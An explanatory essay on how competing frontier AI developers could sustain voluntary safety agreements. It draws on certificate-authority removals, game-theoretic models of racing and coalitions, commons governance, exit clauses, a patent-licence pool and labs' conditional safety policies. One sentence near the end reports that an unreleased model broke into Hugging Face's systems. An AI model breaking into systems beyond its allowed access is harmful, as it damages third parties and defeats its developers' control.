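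The flaw had lasted almost 18 months. Two rounds of independent audits missed it, and Sectigo had added its own signature to all eight certificates. A public clue appeared in June 2025, when Mozilla's monitoring service reported invalid signatures on six of eMudhra's revocation lists (Mozilla, *eMudhra*, 2025). According to Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, quoted in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*, eMudhra re-signed the lists with the same weak keys.

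The browser makers moved fast once Wayne reported the keys. According to eMudhra's timeline (2026), Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October, and its block had reached every Firefox user with standard settings by 22:59. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that Google blocked the certificates the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Before Google blocked the weak intermediates, it found no website certificates from them in the public logs. That is reassuring for people whose browsers require logging, but a forger attacking other software would have had no reason to log the certificates.

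Within a week, eMudhra announced that it would stop selling website certificates. The business brought in only about 1 per cent of eMudhra's revenue, yet the company's shares fell 40 per cent in two days, according to *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026). One group of American customers had to replace about 30,800 certificates. The company moved most of its other customers to rival certificate issuers for free.

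The browser makers chose different penalties for eMudhra's remaining roots. Google and Mozilla decided to let existing certificates expire. Apple decided to reject them all on 30 November, and Microsoft said it would remove all ten remaining roots from its products starting 16 November.

The browser makers' blocks had less effect outside browsers. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reports that curl, a standard tool for fetching web content, still accepted the weak certificates on Macs after Apple had blocked them. Apple fixed this in a later update, but many payment terminals, routers and old phones rarely receive updates, and some may accept forged certificates for years.

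### Why removal is such an effective threat

Browser makers can discipline certificate issuers without a regulator largely because the evidence is good. Wayne signed a short message with each of eMudhra's keys, and anyone who doubted him could recover the keys independently. Few warnings on the fediverse are as easy to check. In the Entrust case, the evidence built up more slowly, through public incident reports. Without that record, each lapse might have looked minor.

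It also helps that only four companies hold the lists. Each can act without persuading the others, and each has its own reason to act, which is to protect its users from theft. An authority rejected by one browser cannot make up the loss by finding more customers among people who use other browsers. Suppliers of cloud computing and advanced chips might hold a similar position in AI.

Certificate authorities are easy to replace. Certificates from different authorities do the same job, so Entrust's customers could buy from a competitor and carry on much as before. Browser makers can therefore threaten to remove an authority without putting the web at risk. That threat would be far less credible if only four or five authorities existed and each sold something the others could not match, which is roughly the situation among frontier AI developers.

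Notice periods reduce the damage to customers further. Under the method Google used with Entrust, websites could switch when their certificates were due for renewal anyway, and Chrome users saw few broken pages. But a grace period is safe only if the authority has merely been careless, because delay leaves people exposed when criminals might already hold the keys, as at DigiNotar. Customers can suffer for an authority's mistakes even when browsers continue to trust it. In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA discovered that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy, and it had five days under the rules to revoke them. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, told administrators that some of them would have to replace the same certificates twice.

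### Who disciplines the browser makers?

A certificate authority removed from a browser's trusted list can appeal to no independent body except a court. CESNET describes the forum as "primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft, and Mozilla", and the events of 2020 support that description. Google also runs a certificate authority, so the people who manage Chrome's list judge their employer's competitors.

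The removal of TrustCor in 2022 shows how wide this discretion is. *The Washington Post* had reported that the authority shared officers with a company that distributed spyware. TrustCor dismissed the reports as "rumour and innuendo", and nobody showed that it had issued a false certificate. Mozilla and Microsoft removed it anyway, according to IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022). Mozilla held that such close ties to a distributor of malware were unacceptable in themselves. A court would probably have wanted proof of an offence, but a browser maker has to decide whether its users should go on bearing the risk, and because a certificate authority can impersonate any website, proof may come too late to protect them.

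Defenders can also point to how openly the browser makers work. Mozilla discusses applications and breaches on a public mailing list, where the authority concerned can reply. Google publishes many of its plans as proposals first, and its *Moving Forward, Together* says that comments from authorities shaped the limit on how long a root may stay in Chrome. A business that disagrees with one of Chrome's removals can set its own computers to keep trusting the authority, as Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* explained to Entrust's customers. Government approval is not clearly safer. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) pointed out that Fina was on the European Union's official list of trusted providers, but Microsoft was the only one of the four browser makers that accepted it.

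These are good reasons to prefer the present system to one with no discipline at all, but they do not make the browser makers accountable, because the losing side has no power to overturn a published decision. The arrangement is tolerable mostly because browser makers have little to gain from removing a competent certificate authority, and Google weakens that safeguard by owning an authority itself. The conflict of interest would be much worse if a gatekeeper for AI also trained its own frontier models.

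## When do rivals keep an agreement that nobody enforces from above?

A certificate issuer obeys browser makers because it cannot do business without them. Frontier developers don't depend on one another in this way. If one of them skips a burdensome safety step, the others' simplest penalty is to stop taking that step too. That threat can be enough to keep rivals to an agreement if they expect to compete for a long time and can discover breaches quickly.

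### The safety game, round after round

In a single round of the safety game, both developers skip the step and get 1 each. They would get 3 each if both complied, but either could then get 5 by skipping alone.

Now suppose A and B play again with every new model they release. Each follows what game theorists call a grim trigger, complying until it discovers that the other has skipped, then skipping forever.

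Whether A sticks to this depends on how much it cares about later rounds. Its discount factor, δ, is what a gain of 1 in the next round is worth to it today. This ranges from 0, if A cares only about the present, to 1, if it is perfectly patient. Suppose a breach stays hidden for L rounds, including the round in which it begins. If A always complies, it gets 3 in every round. If it cheats, it gets 5 in each of those L rounds, while B unknowingly keeps complying, and 1 in every round after that.

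The rounds after the discovery make up a fraction δ^L (δ raised to the power L) of the value of an endless stream of equal payments. The first L rounds make up the rest. So A does at least as well by complying if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ^L) + 1 × δ^L

which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If A cheats, it gains an extra 2 in each early round and loses 2 in each later one, so it will keep the agreement only if the later rounds are worth at least half of the total.

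| Rounds before discovery (L) | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

The race might also end, perhaps because one developer gains a lead that nobody can close. Future rounds count only if they happen, so a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round multiplies δ by 0.9. If the race is certain to continue, a patient developer with a δ of 0.95 will comply as long as a breach would stay hidden for no more than 13 rounds. That limit falls to 4 rounds with a 10 per cent chance of ending, and to 2 with a 20 per cent chance. Developers that believe a decisive breakthrough is close therefore have much less reason to keep a promise.

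An agreement is even harder to keep when both developers know which round is last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both skip the step then. Because both will skip it anyway, neither has a reason to take it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to skip in every round, A does best to skip too, however patient it is. Under the grim trigger, one mistaken accusation would also end cooperation for good, and the punisher suffers as much as the cheat. A cheat can foresee that both would gain by forgiving a breach and going back to 3 each, which makes the threat less credible. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, addresses this problem by considering only "renegotiation-proof" agreements, whose penalties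 the parties would not jointly prefer to call off.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

Developers also choose how fast to work, and the danger grows as they progress. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose capabilities can outpace safety knowledge, and the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, no promise to slow down holds, because either firm would do better by racing. When the risk is high, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing is not stable. At intermediate levels of risk, joint racing and joint restraint are both stable.

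The boundaries depend on three quantities. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Restraint becomes possible once the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable once that rate exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with it.

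In the middle range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one worked example, a firm slightly in the lead expects its rival to race whatever happens. The leader's payoff is about 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up, so it races.

Detection also matters most in this range. If firms can hide progress until they deploy it, joint restraint survives there only when the lag is below a certain threshold. At low risk, even the shortest lag is too long, and at high risk firms can sustain restraint with any lag. (Ways to shorten the lag are a separate problem.)

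At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a second model, in which stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, it is stable for both to stop immediately and also for both to race forever.

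Faster detection doesn't always help in this second model. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof, but if both wait, neither stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection becomes very fast. Developers that want a mutual pause may therefore need to commit to a common date as well as to inspections.

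People in a laboratory behave partly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, which is the kind of retaliation a grim trigger relies on. They were also more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind, so a developer that is behind may break an agreement the leaders are keeping. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference. The findings about retaliation and falling behind come from exploratory analyses. Also, players' unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

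An agreement may also hold at first and fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach it at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. As the time left to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. The dates rest on invented national payoffs, but the mechanism would apply equally to companies that stopped training larger models while they kept buying chips.

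### Why some would rather stay outside

When there are more than two developers, some may prefer to let the others comply. Barrett's 1994 article models how many parties join an environmental treaty that no third party can enforce, and a simplified version of the model works for companies.

Six developers can each pay 10 for a safety measure that is worth 4 to every developer, including the one that pays. A developer acting alone would lose 6 by paying, so it doesn't. Members of an agreement decide together and pay only if doing so leaves them better off.

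| Members that pay | Each member nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 14 | – |

Two members would lose by paying, so an agreement needs at least three. A group of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop paying, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. A fourth developer has no reason to join, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get only 6 by joining. Larger groups break up for the same reason. In a group of six, each member gets 14, but one that left would get 20 if the other five kept paying.

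The agreement therefore settles at three members, who net 2 each, while the three outsiders get 12 each. In total the developers gain 42, half of the 84 they would have gained if all six had joined.

Larger benefits make this worse. If each payment were worth 6 to every developer, paying would be worthwhile with only two members, and nobody else would join. The total gain would be 52 out of a possible 156. If each payment were worth only 1.8, nobody would gain unless all six paid, so all six would join, for a gain of 0.8 each. In this example, every developer joins only when there is little to gain from full membership. In both of Barrett's models, self-enforcing treaties can do little to improve matters.

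The example assumes that every payment adds the same protection, which may not be true of AI risk. If the danger comes mainly from the most reckless developer, five careful companies get little protection while the sixth races ahead. Each developer then gains less from free-riding on the others' restraint, but any one of them can ruin the agreement for the rest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example of that case, in which three labs compete for a commercial prize. Each lab bears only a third of the extra risk its speed creates for the industry, but gets the full increase in its own chance of winning.

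| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One lab | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 6% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 per cent. But they still race, and slowing down alone achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule would.

Gan took the starting figure of 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make the labs race, so these percentages are not forecasts. With a starting figure of 25 per cent, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

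Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that each lab picks one level of effort and keeps to it, which leaves rivals no chance to punish a breach. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models sometimes sustain restraint because they can respond to each other.

Voluntary safety commitments that do not limit speed also lose some of their effect, because labs respond to the lower risk by putting more of their computing power into research. If every lab spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, and it would fall further without this response. Gan draws the same lesson for the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

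Competition gets harder to restrain as the number of firms grows. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

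### Making it worth joining

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have signed. If the agreement requires all six developers to sign, one that holds out gets 0 instead of 20, so it does better to sign and get 14. The conditional pause that Hassabis and Amodei favoured is an informal version of such a clause.

Rivals may not believe a clause that makes the agreement depend on all six signing. If five have signed and the sixth refuses, the five would still gain 10 each by going ahead without the sixth. The sixth can foresee this and hold out for 20. Such a clause works better when the signatories cannot easily waive it, or when partial compliance would be worthless to them.

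The other approach is to form a club that reserves some benefits for its members. A developer that joins a group of three or more gives up 10 and gets back 4, a net loss of 6. A members-only benefit worth more than 6 would make joining worthwhile whatever the group's size, so all six developers would sign. Early warnings about security flaws could be such a benefit if outsiders could not get them elsewhere. Safer AI could not, because outsiders benefit from it too.

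Clubs can also penalize outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and considers trade restrictions as a way to do both. But he worries that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases. AI developers could likewise make one agreement on security and another on testing, so that a dispute over one did not end both.

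Some proposals for AI rely on governments to make membership attractive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends that a coalition of democracies restrict market access for AI services that lack safety certification. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests a law requiring developers to carry insurance, preferably from a mutual that they own together. The insurer would set safety conditions for the whole industry. Either plan would deal with free riders more firmly than a voluntary club, but only because governments would enforce it.

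*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, points out that a coalition of all the parties can be efficient for its members but a cartel from everyone else's point of view. It also suggests that software agents could post bonds and forfeit them if they leave, though a party facing that penalty has to be surer of the agreement before it joins.

### Evidence from fisheries, forests and canals

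Many communities do better than the six developers in the example. Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources such as fishing grounds, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the others. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements for managing these resources seemed to share.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that bore on these principles. The studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), though the nine purely theoretical ones averaged only 2.33. The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases, splitting each of three principles in two. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

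| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 29 | 13 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
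| Penalties that rise with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| Governments respect the right to organise | 35 | 16 |
| Small bodies nested within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Accountable monitors have the strongest record. Of 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, while 8 of the 10 without them failed. Simply having monitors was a weaker sign of success. In Nepal, villagers at one forest paid and supervised their own guards, who controlled logging. At another forest, local authorities paid the guards, and overcutting was becoming a problem.

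These are correlations among cases that researchers chose to write about, and many case reports did not mention every principle. Cause and effect can also be reversed. One study of 95 forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already doing badly. Some critics add that close-knit communities manage without formal penalties and prefer to spend their time reaching consensus.

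Some of these communities did have an authority above them. Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts approved more than a century ago. In eastern Spain, a tribunal has met weekly in Valencia for at least five centuries to settle water disputes. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, which applies Ostrom's ideas to AI, accepts that professional bodies can govern many uses of the technology, but leaves the security of frontier models and limits on dangerous capabilities to states.

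Laboratory experiments make it easier to separate causes. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight people tokens to invest either at a fixed return or in a shared pool. The pool paid well when total investment was low, but heavy investment by everyone destroyed most of the gain. In some versions, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. The percentages below show the share of the maximum possible gain that groups obtained when each person had 25 tokens a round.

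| What participants could do | Share of greatest possible gain | After paying fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone more than doubled the yield, although no promise was binding. Fines without talk left people worse off than no fines, once the researchers counted what the fines cost. Groups that discussed the problem and then chose to have penalties did best, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

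A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, casts more doubt on penalties. Letting participants fine each other did not raise cooperation or yields, whether or not they could talk, while talking worked well without fines. Both experiments suggest that developers should agree on what counts as a breach before they start penalising each other. Neither shows that talking would be enough for companies, which answer to investors outside the talks and face far larger temptations than students playing for small sums.

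### Reputation among strangers

When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, one can punish the other for cheating. Medieval merchants often dealt with someone only once, so they needed a way for other merchants to punish cheats. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how private judges could have made this possible at the Champagne fairs in France.

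Before a deal, a merchant pays a judge to check whether the other party has failed to pay an earlier judgment. If the record is clean, they trade. If one of them cheats, the other can appeal to the judge, but only if he made this check. The judge can award damages but cannot force anyone to pay. He records any unpaid award, and merchants who consult him later will not deal with the debtor.

The system works only if checks and appeals are cheap enough to be worth making, a cheat values future trade more than the damages he would have to pay, and the judge values his fees more than bribes. Historians dispute how well the model fits Champagne. Sheilagh Ogilvie and Jeremy Edwards have argued that public courts and rulers' officials did much of the enforcement there.

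There is a similar argument about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas who could easily have cheated them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the merchants hired only within their own group, passed on news of misconduct and jointly refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

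Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reread the letters and found the evidence for such collective boycotts thin. They argued that the traders also used courts and worked with outsiders. Greif replied the same year that the courts played only a marginal part in disputes with overseas agents, and that many of his critics' examples concerned other legal business, such as settling the estates of dead merchants. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree partly about how to read a small number of letters, so the Maghribis are weak evidence that reputation can replace law altogether.

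The judge's record is the more useful idea for AI. Frontier developers rarely need to trade with one another, so a reputation for breaking safety promises would hurt a developer mainly if customers, cloud providers or skilled staff consulted the record and acted on it.

### How well frontier developers fit

Like the Maine lobster fishermen, frontier developers are few and could all be harmed by the same disaster. They also expect to deal with one another again with each new generation of models. Each can follow the others' public releases and help write any common rules.

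Other conditions may not hold. New companies can catch up, so the group has no fixed boundary. It is hard to keep each company's contribution in proportion to its benefit, because a company about to take the lead gives up far more by pausing than one that is falling behind. Developers that expect AI to speed up its own development may also think that only a few important rounds remain, which leaves them less future cooperation to lose by breaking the agreement.

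Ostrom's principles fit AI developers worst on monitoring, where the principles have their strongest support, because much of a developer's work stays hidden until release. If releases come every six months and a breach takes two releases to discover, the developer that cheats has a year's advantage before anyone responds. To keep the agreement in the safety game, developers would then need a discount factor of at least 0.71 per release, after allowing for the chance that the race ends first.

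## What does the right to leave do to an agreement?

A developer that no longer wants to take a burdensome safety step can cheat and hope nobody notices, or it can leave the agreement openly. Members of a federation have to keep the right to leave, because without it they would no longer control their own work. But that right affects how members treat each other even if nobody uses it.

### Exit and voice

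In his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for someone unhappy with an organisation: leaving (exit) or staying to press for change (voice). Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if the person complaining could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have pressed hardest for change, tend to leave first.

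Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway ran badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who minded the delays most switched to lorries, so the railway lost its sharpest critics. Their leaving did little to alarm the railway's managers, because public money covered its losses.

Managers also learn little from an exit about what went wrong. Amodei (2026) describes one way around this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice, though he is praising his own company's influence and names no examples. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a former Anthropic employee who had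 resigned over safety concerns spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. His resignation gave the protesters a credible speaker, but it also meant that Anthropic had one fewer internal critic.

Hirschman noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. Similarly, a developer that leaves a safety agreement can still suffer from an accident at a developer that stayed, so it has a stake in rules it no longer helps to write.

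### How LibreOffice left OpenOffice

The free office program OpenOffice.org shows both of Hirschman's effects. Sun Microsystems published the code in 2000 and raised the possibility of an independent foundation to run the project. Ten years later there was still no foundation, and Oracle had bought Sun. In September 2010 a group of leading contributors set up their own, the Document Foundation, and released a fork called LibreOffice. They invited Oracle to join them and donate the OpenOffice name. Oracle declined, and its representatives asked members of the project's community council to resign if they had joined the new foundation.

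Within nine months, Oracle had given up OpenOffice and transferred its code and name to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. This ended single-company control of the project, which years of requests had failed to do. The fork probably hastened Oracle's decision, though Oracle was also cutting back other free software it had acquired from Sun.

By then the people who had campaigned for independence were working on LibreOffice. Apache's version never attracted enough programmers. In September 2016 the project's volunteer chair opened a discussion about retiring it, because the remaining developers were struggling to fix security flaws.

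The leavers could copy the code legally and at almost no cost, but they needed a new name, because Oracle owned the old one, and they had to win over programmers and users again. Many programmers followed them, partly because companies such as Novell and Red Hat paid staff to work on LibreOffice. Most Linux distributors soon switched, but many people who downloaded the program themselves kept looking for the old name. In 2020 the Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell OpenOffice's users that LibreOffice existed.

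A group that left a federation of AI developers could easily copy its rulebook, but a frontier model is much harder to fork than an office program. The group would then have to persuade cloud providers, insurers and governments to take the new body seriously.

### Writing an exit clause

The simplest exit clause lets a member leave at once. This makes joining less daunting, but it gives the other members no warning. In the safety game, the developer that leaves gets 5 a round instead of 3, and the other gets 0 until it reacts, after which both get 1.

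Suppose that B needs three rounds to change its plans after learning that A is leaving, and that A must keep complying during any notice period. These are the results over five rounds.

| What A does | A's payoff in each round | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Leaves without notice | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Gives one round's notice | 3, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 15 | 5 |
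| Gives two rounds' notice | 3, 3, 5, 1, 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Gives three rounds' notice | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 11 |

Each round in which A skips while B still complies gives A 2 more than staying would, and each round after B reacts gives it 2 less. Without notice, A gets three profitable rounds, and each round of notice removes one. Once the notice is at least as long as B's reaction time, A's payoff per round drops straight from 3 to 1, so A gains nothing by leaving, however impatient it is and however soon the race might end.

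This works only if A complies during the notice period. Once A announces its departure, B will stop complying whatever A does, so the threat of retaliation no longer restrains A. A would gain 6 by skipping the step in all three rounds. To deter this, each member could lodge a deposit worth more than 6 and forfeit it if it breaks the rules during its notice period, provided the others can detect the breach.

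Members also have to agree on how the notice period runs. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal that June with one day left. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had only to wait out that one day.

Some obligations can continue after a member leaves. For example, a former member might still have to keep other members' secrets or report accidents involving any model it trained during its membership.

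An agreement can also release everyone else once one member leaves. Like a minimum-participation clause, this strongly deters leaving, because a leaver can no longer free-ride on the others' restraint. But if a member leaves anyway, that restraint ends for everyone.

A milder clause lets the remaining members loosen their limits only as far as they need to keep up with those outside the agreement. In a 1936 naval treaty, Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed higher limits if other countries did not accept these. Japan stayed out, and by mid-1938 the limits had risen to 45,000 tons and 16 inches.

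### A licence that outlives membership

Members of the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) can leave, but they can't take back what they have given. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies launched it in April 2026. Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) reports that it had 11 members by late November, after Canon and Fujitsu joined. The annual fee is $25,000, though early-stage companies may get a discount. OpenAI, Google and xAI are not members.

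A patent owner can sue anyone who uses its invention without permission. In its launch statement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) said AI patent filings had grown by more than 2,000 per cent in ten years, and warned that some patents would end up with firms that make their money from lawsuits. The foundation's members therefore license their patents to one another for free. The licence covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks, and software and services designed mainly to train, test, connect or control them. It excludes hardware and end-user applications, and members do not have to share their models, data or trade secrets.

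An analysis of the membership agreement on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, sets out what happens when a member turns on the others. Four acts can suspend its licence:

- suing another member for patent infringement over the technology that the licence covers
- challenging another member's licensed patent, except in response to such a lawsuit
- giving an outsider material help with either of these
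- appearing on a US government list of restricted parties, if keeping the licence would also violate export controls

Suspension under the export rule is immediate. In the other cases it begins 30 days after the affected member sends a written notice, unless the offender ends the dispute within that time. This notice period makes the agreement far more forgiving than the grim trigger, under which a single breach ends cooperation for good. The agreement does not forbid members to sue each other, but a member that sues loses its licence to the others' patents, while the others keep their licences to its patents.

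SAIL's agreement gives five grounds for ending a membership or suspending a licence: a change of control, one of the four acts above, voluntary withdrawal, failure to pay, and breach of certain warranties. Termination on any other ground is void, so rivals cannot join together to expel a member just because they dislike it. Certificate authorities have no such protection when they deal with browser makers. But a closed list covers only what its drafters foresaw. SAIL's list doesn't include releasing a dangerous model, because SAIL concerns patents. A safety federation would need a ground broad enough to cover new kinds of recklessness, which would also make it easier to abuse.

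A company that leaves SAIL normally loses its licence to the other members' patents. If it leaves voluntarily after paying its fees for at least three years, it keeps its rights to inventions the others have filed by the time it leaves. This exception doesn't apply to a member that stops paying. It also doesn't apply to a member that a non-member takes over, unless the buyer is a financial investor or joins SAIL within six months.

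The licences that a departing member granted never end. They bind anyone who later buys the patents, and extend to later patents that build on the same filings. Mondaq's analysis explains that if departing members could take their patents back, any member could leave and start suing the others.

In the safety game, a developer gains by leaving without warning because it stops complying while the others continue. SAIL reverses this, because a company that leaves in its first three years must keep letting the others use its existing patents, and they owe it nothing in return. It is in the same position as the developer in the game that complies alone and gets 0.

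Permanent grants also limit the power a large member gains by threatening to leave. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports estimates that IBM owned about 60 per cent of the patents that SAIL's licence would cover at launch, Microsoft 32 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent. If grants ended on exit, IBM could threaten to withdraw most of the pool, but because they are permanent, it could withhold only its future inventions.

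Such terms may discourage companies from joining. Legal 500 advises companies that expect to earn money from licensing AI patents to weigh that income against the protection they would receive. The Open Invention Network (2026), on which SAIL is modelled, protects open-source software in a similar way and has more than 4,000 members. Its exit terms are gentler. A member can give 30 days' notice and freeze the exchange, so that the licences in both directions cover only patents from its time as a member. But the network is two decades older than SAIL and was free to join until 2026, so the difference in size is weak evidence about the effect of exit terms.

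Developers could copy SAIL's method for anything they can hand over once, such as a testing method, an accident report or the right to use a safety technique. A court can then uphold the grant after the developer that made it leaves the agreement. But developers cannot hand over an extra month of testing in advance, because they have to repeat it for every new model.

### Escape clauses in safety policies

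Several frontier developers have published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. They made these promises to the public rather than to each other, and each company can rewrite its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises conditional on what rivals do.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards achieve. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if it first rigorously confirms what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, with evidence to support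 that claim.

These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match a competitor, but they still allow safeguards to fall a long way. Suppose two developers with identical clauses both have safeguards of strength 8 on a scale of 10, and a third releases a similar model at strength 3. The first two could each drop to just above 3, so the least careful company would largely set the standard. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Each company might also judge its own reduction harmless even if the reductions together were harmful.

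Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", given how it handles the level of assurance safeguards must provide. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

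Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised from 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

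Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness. Some protections the old policy called for at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

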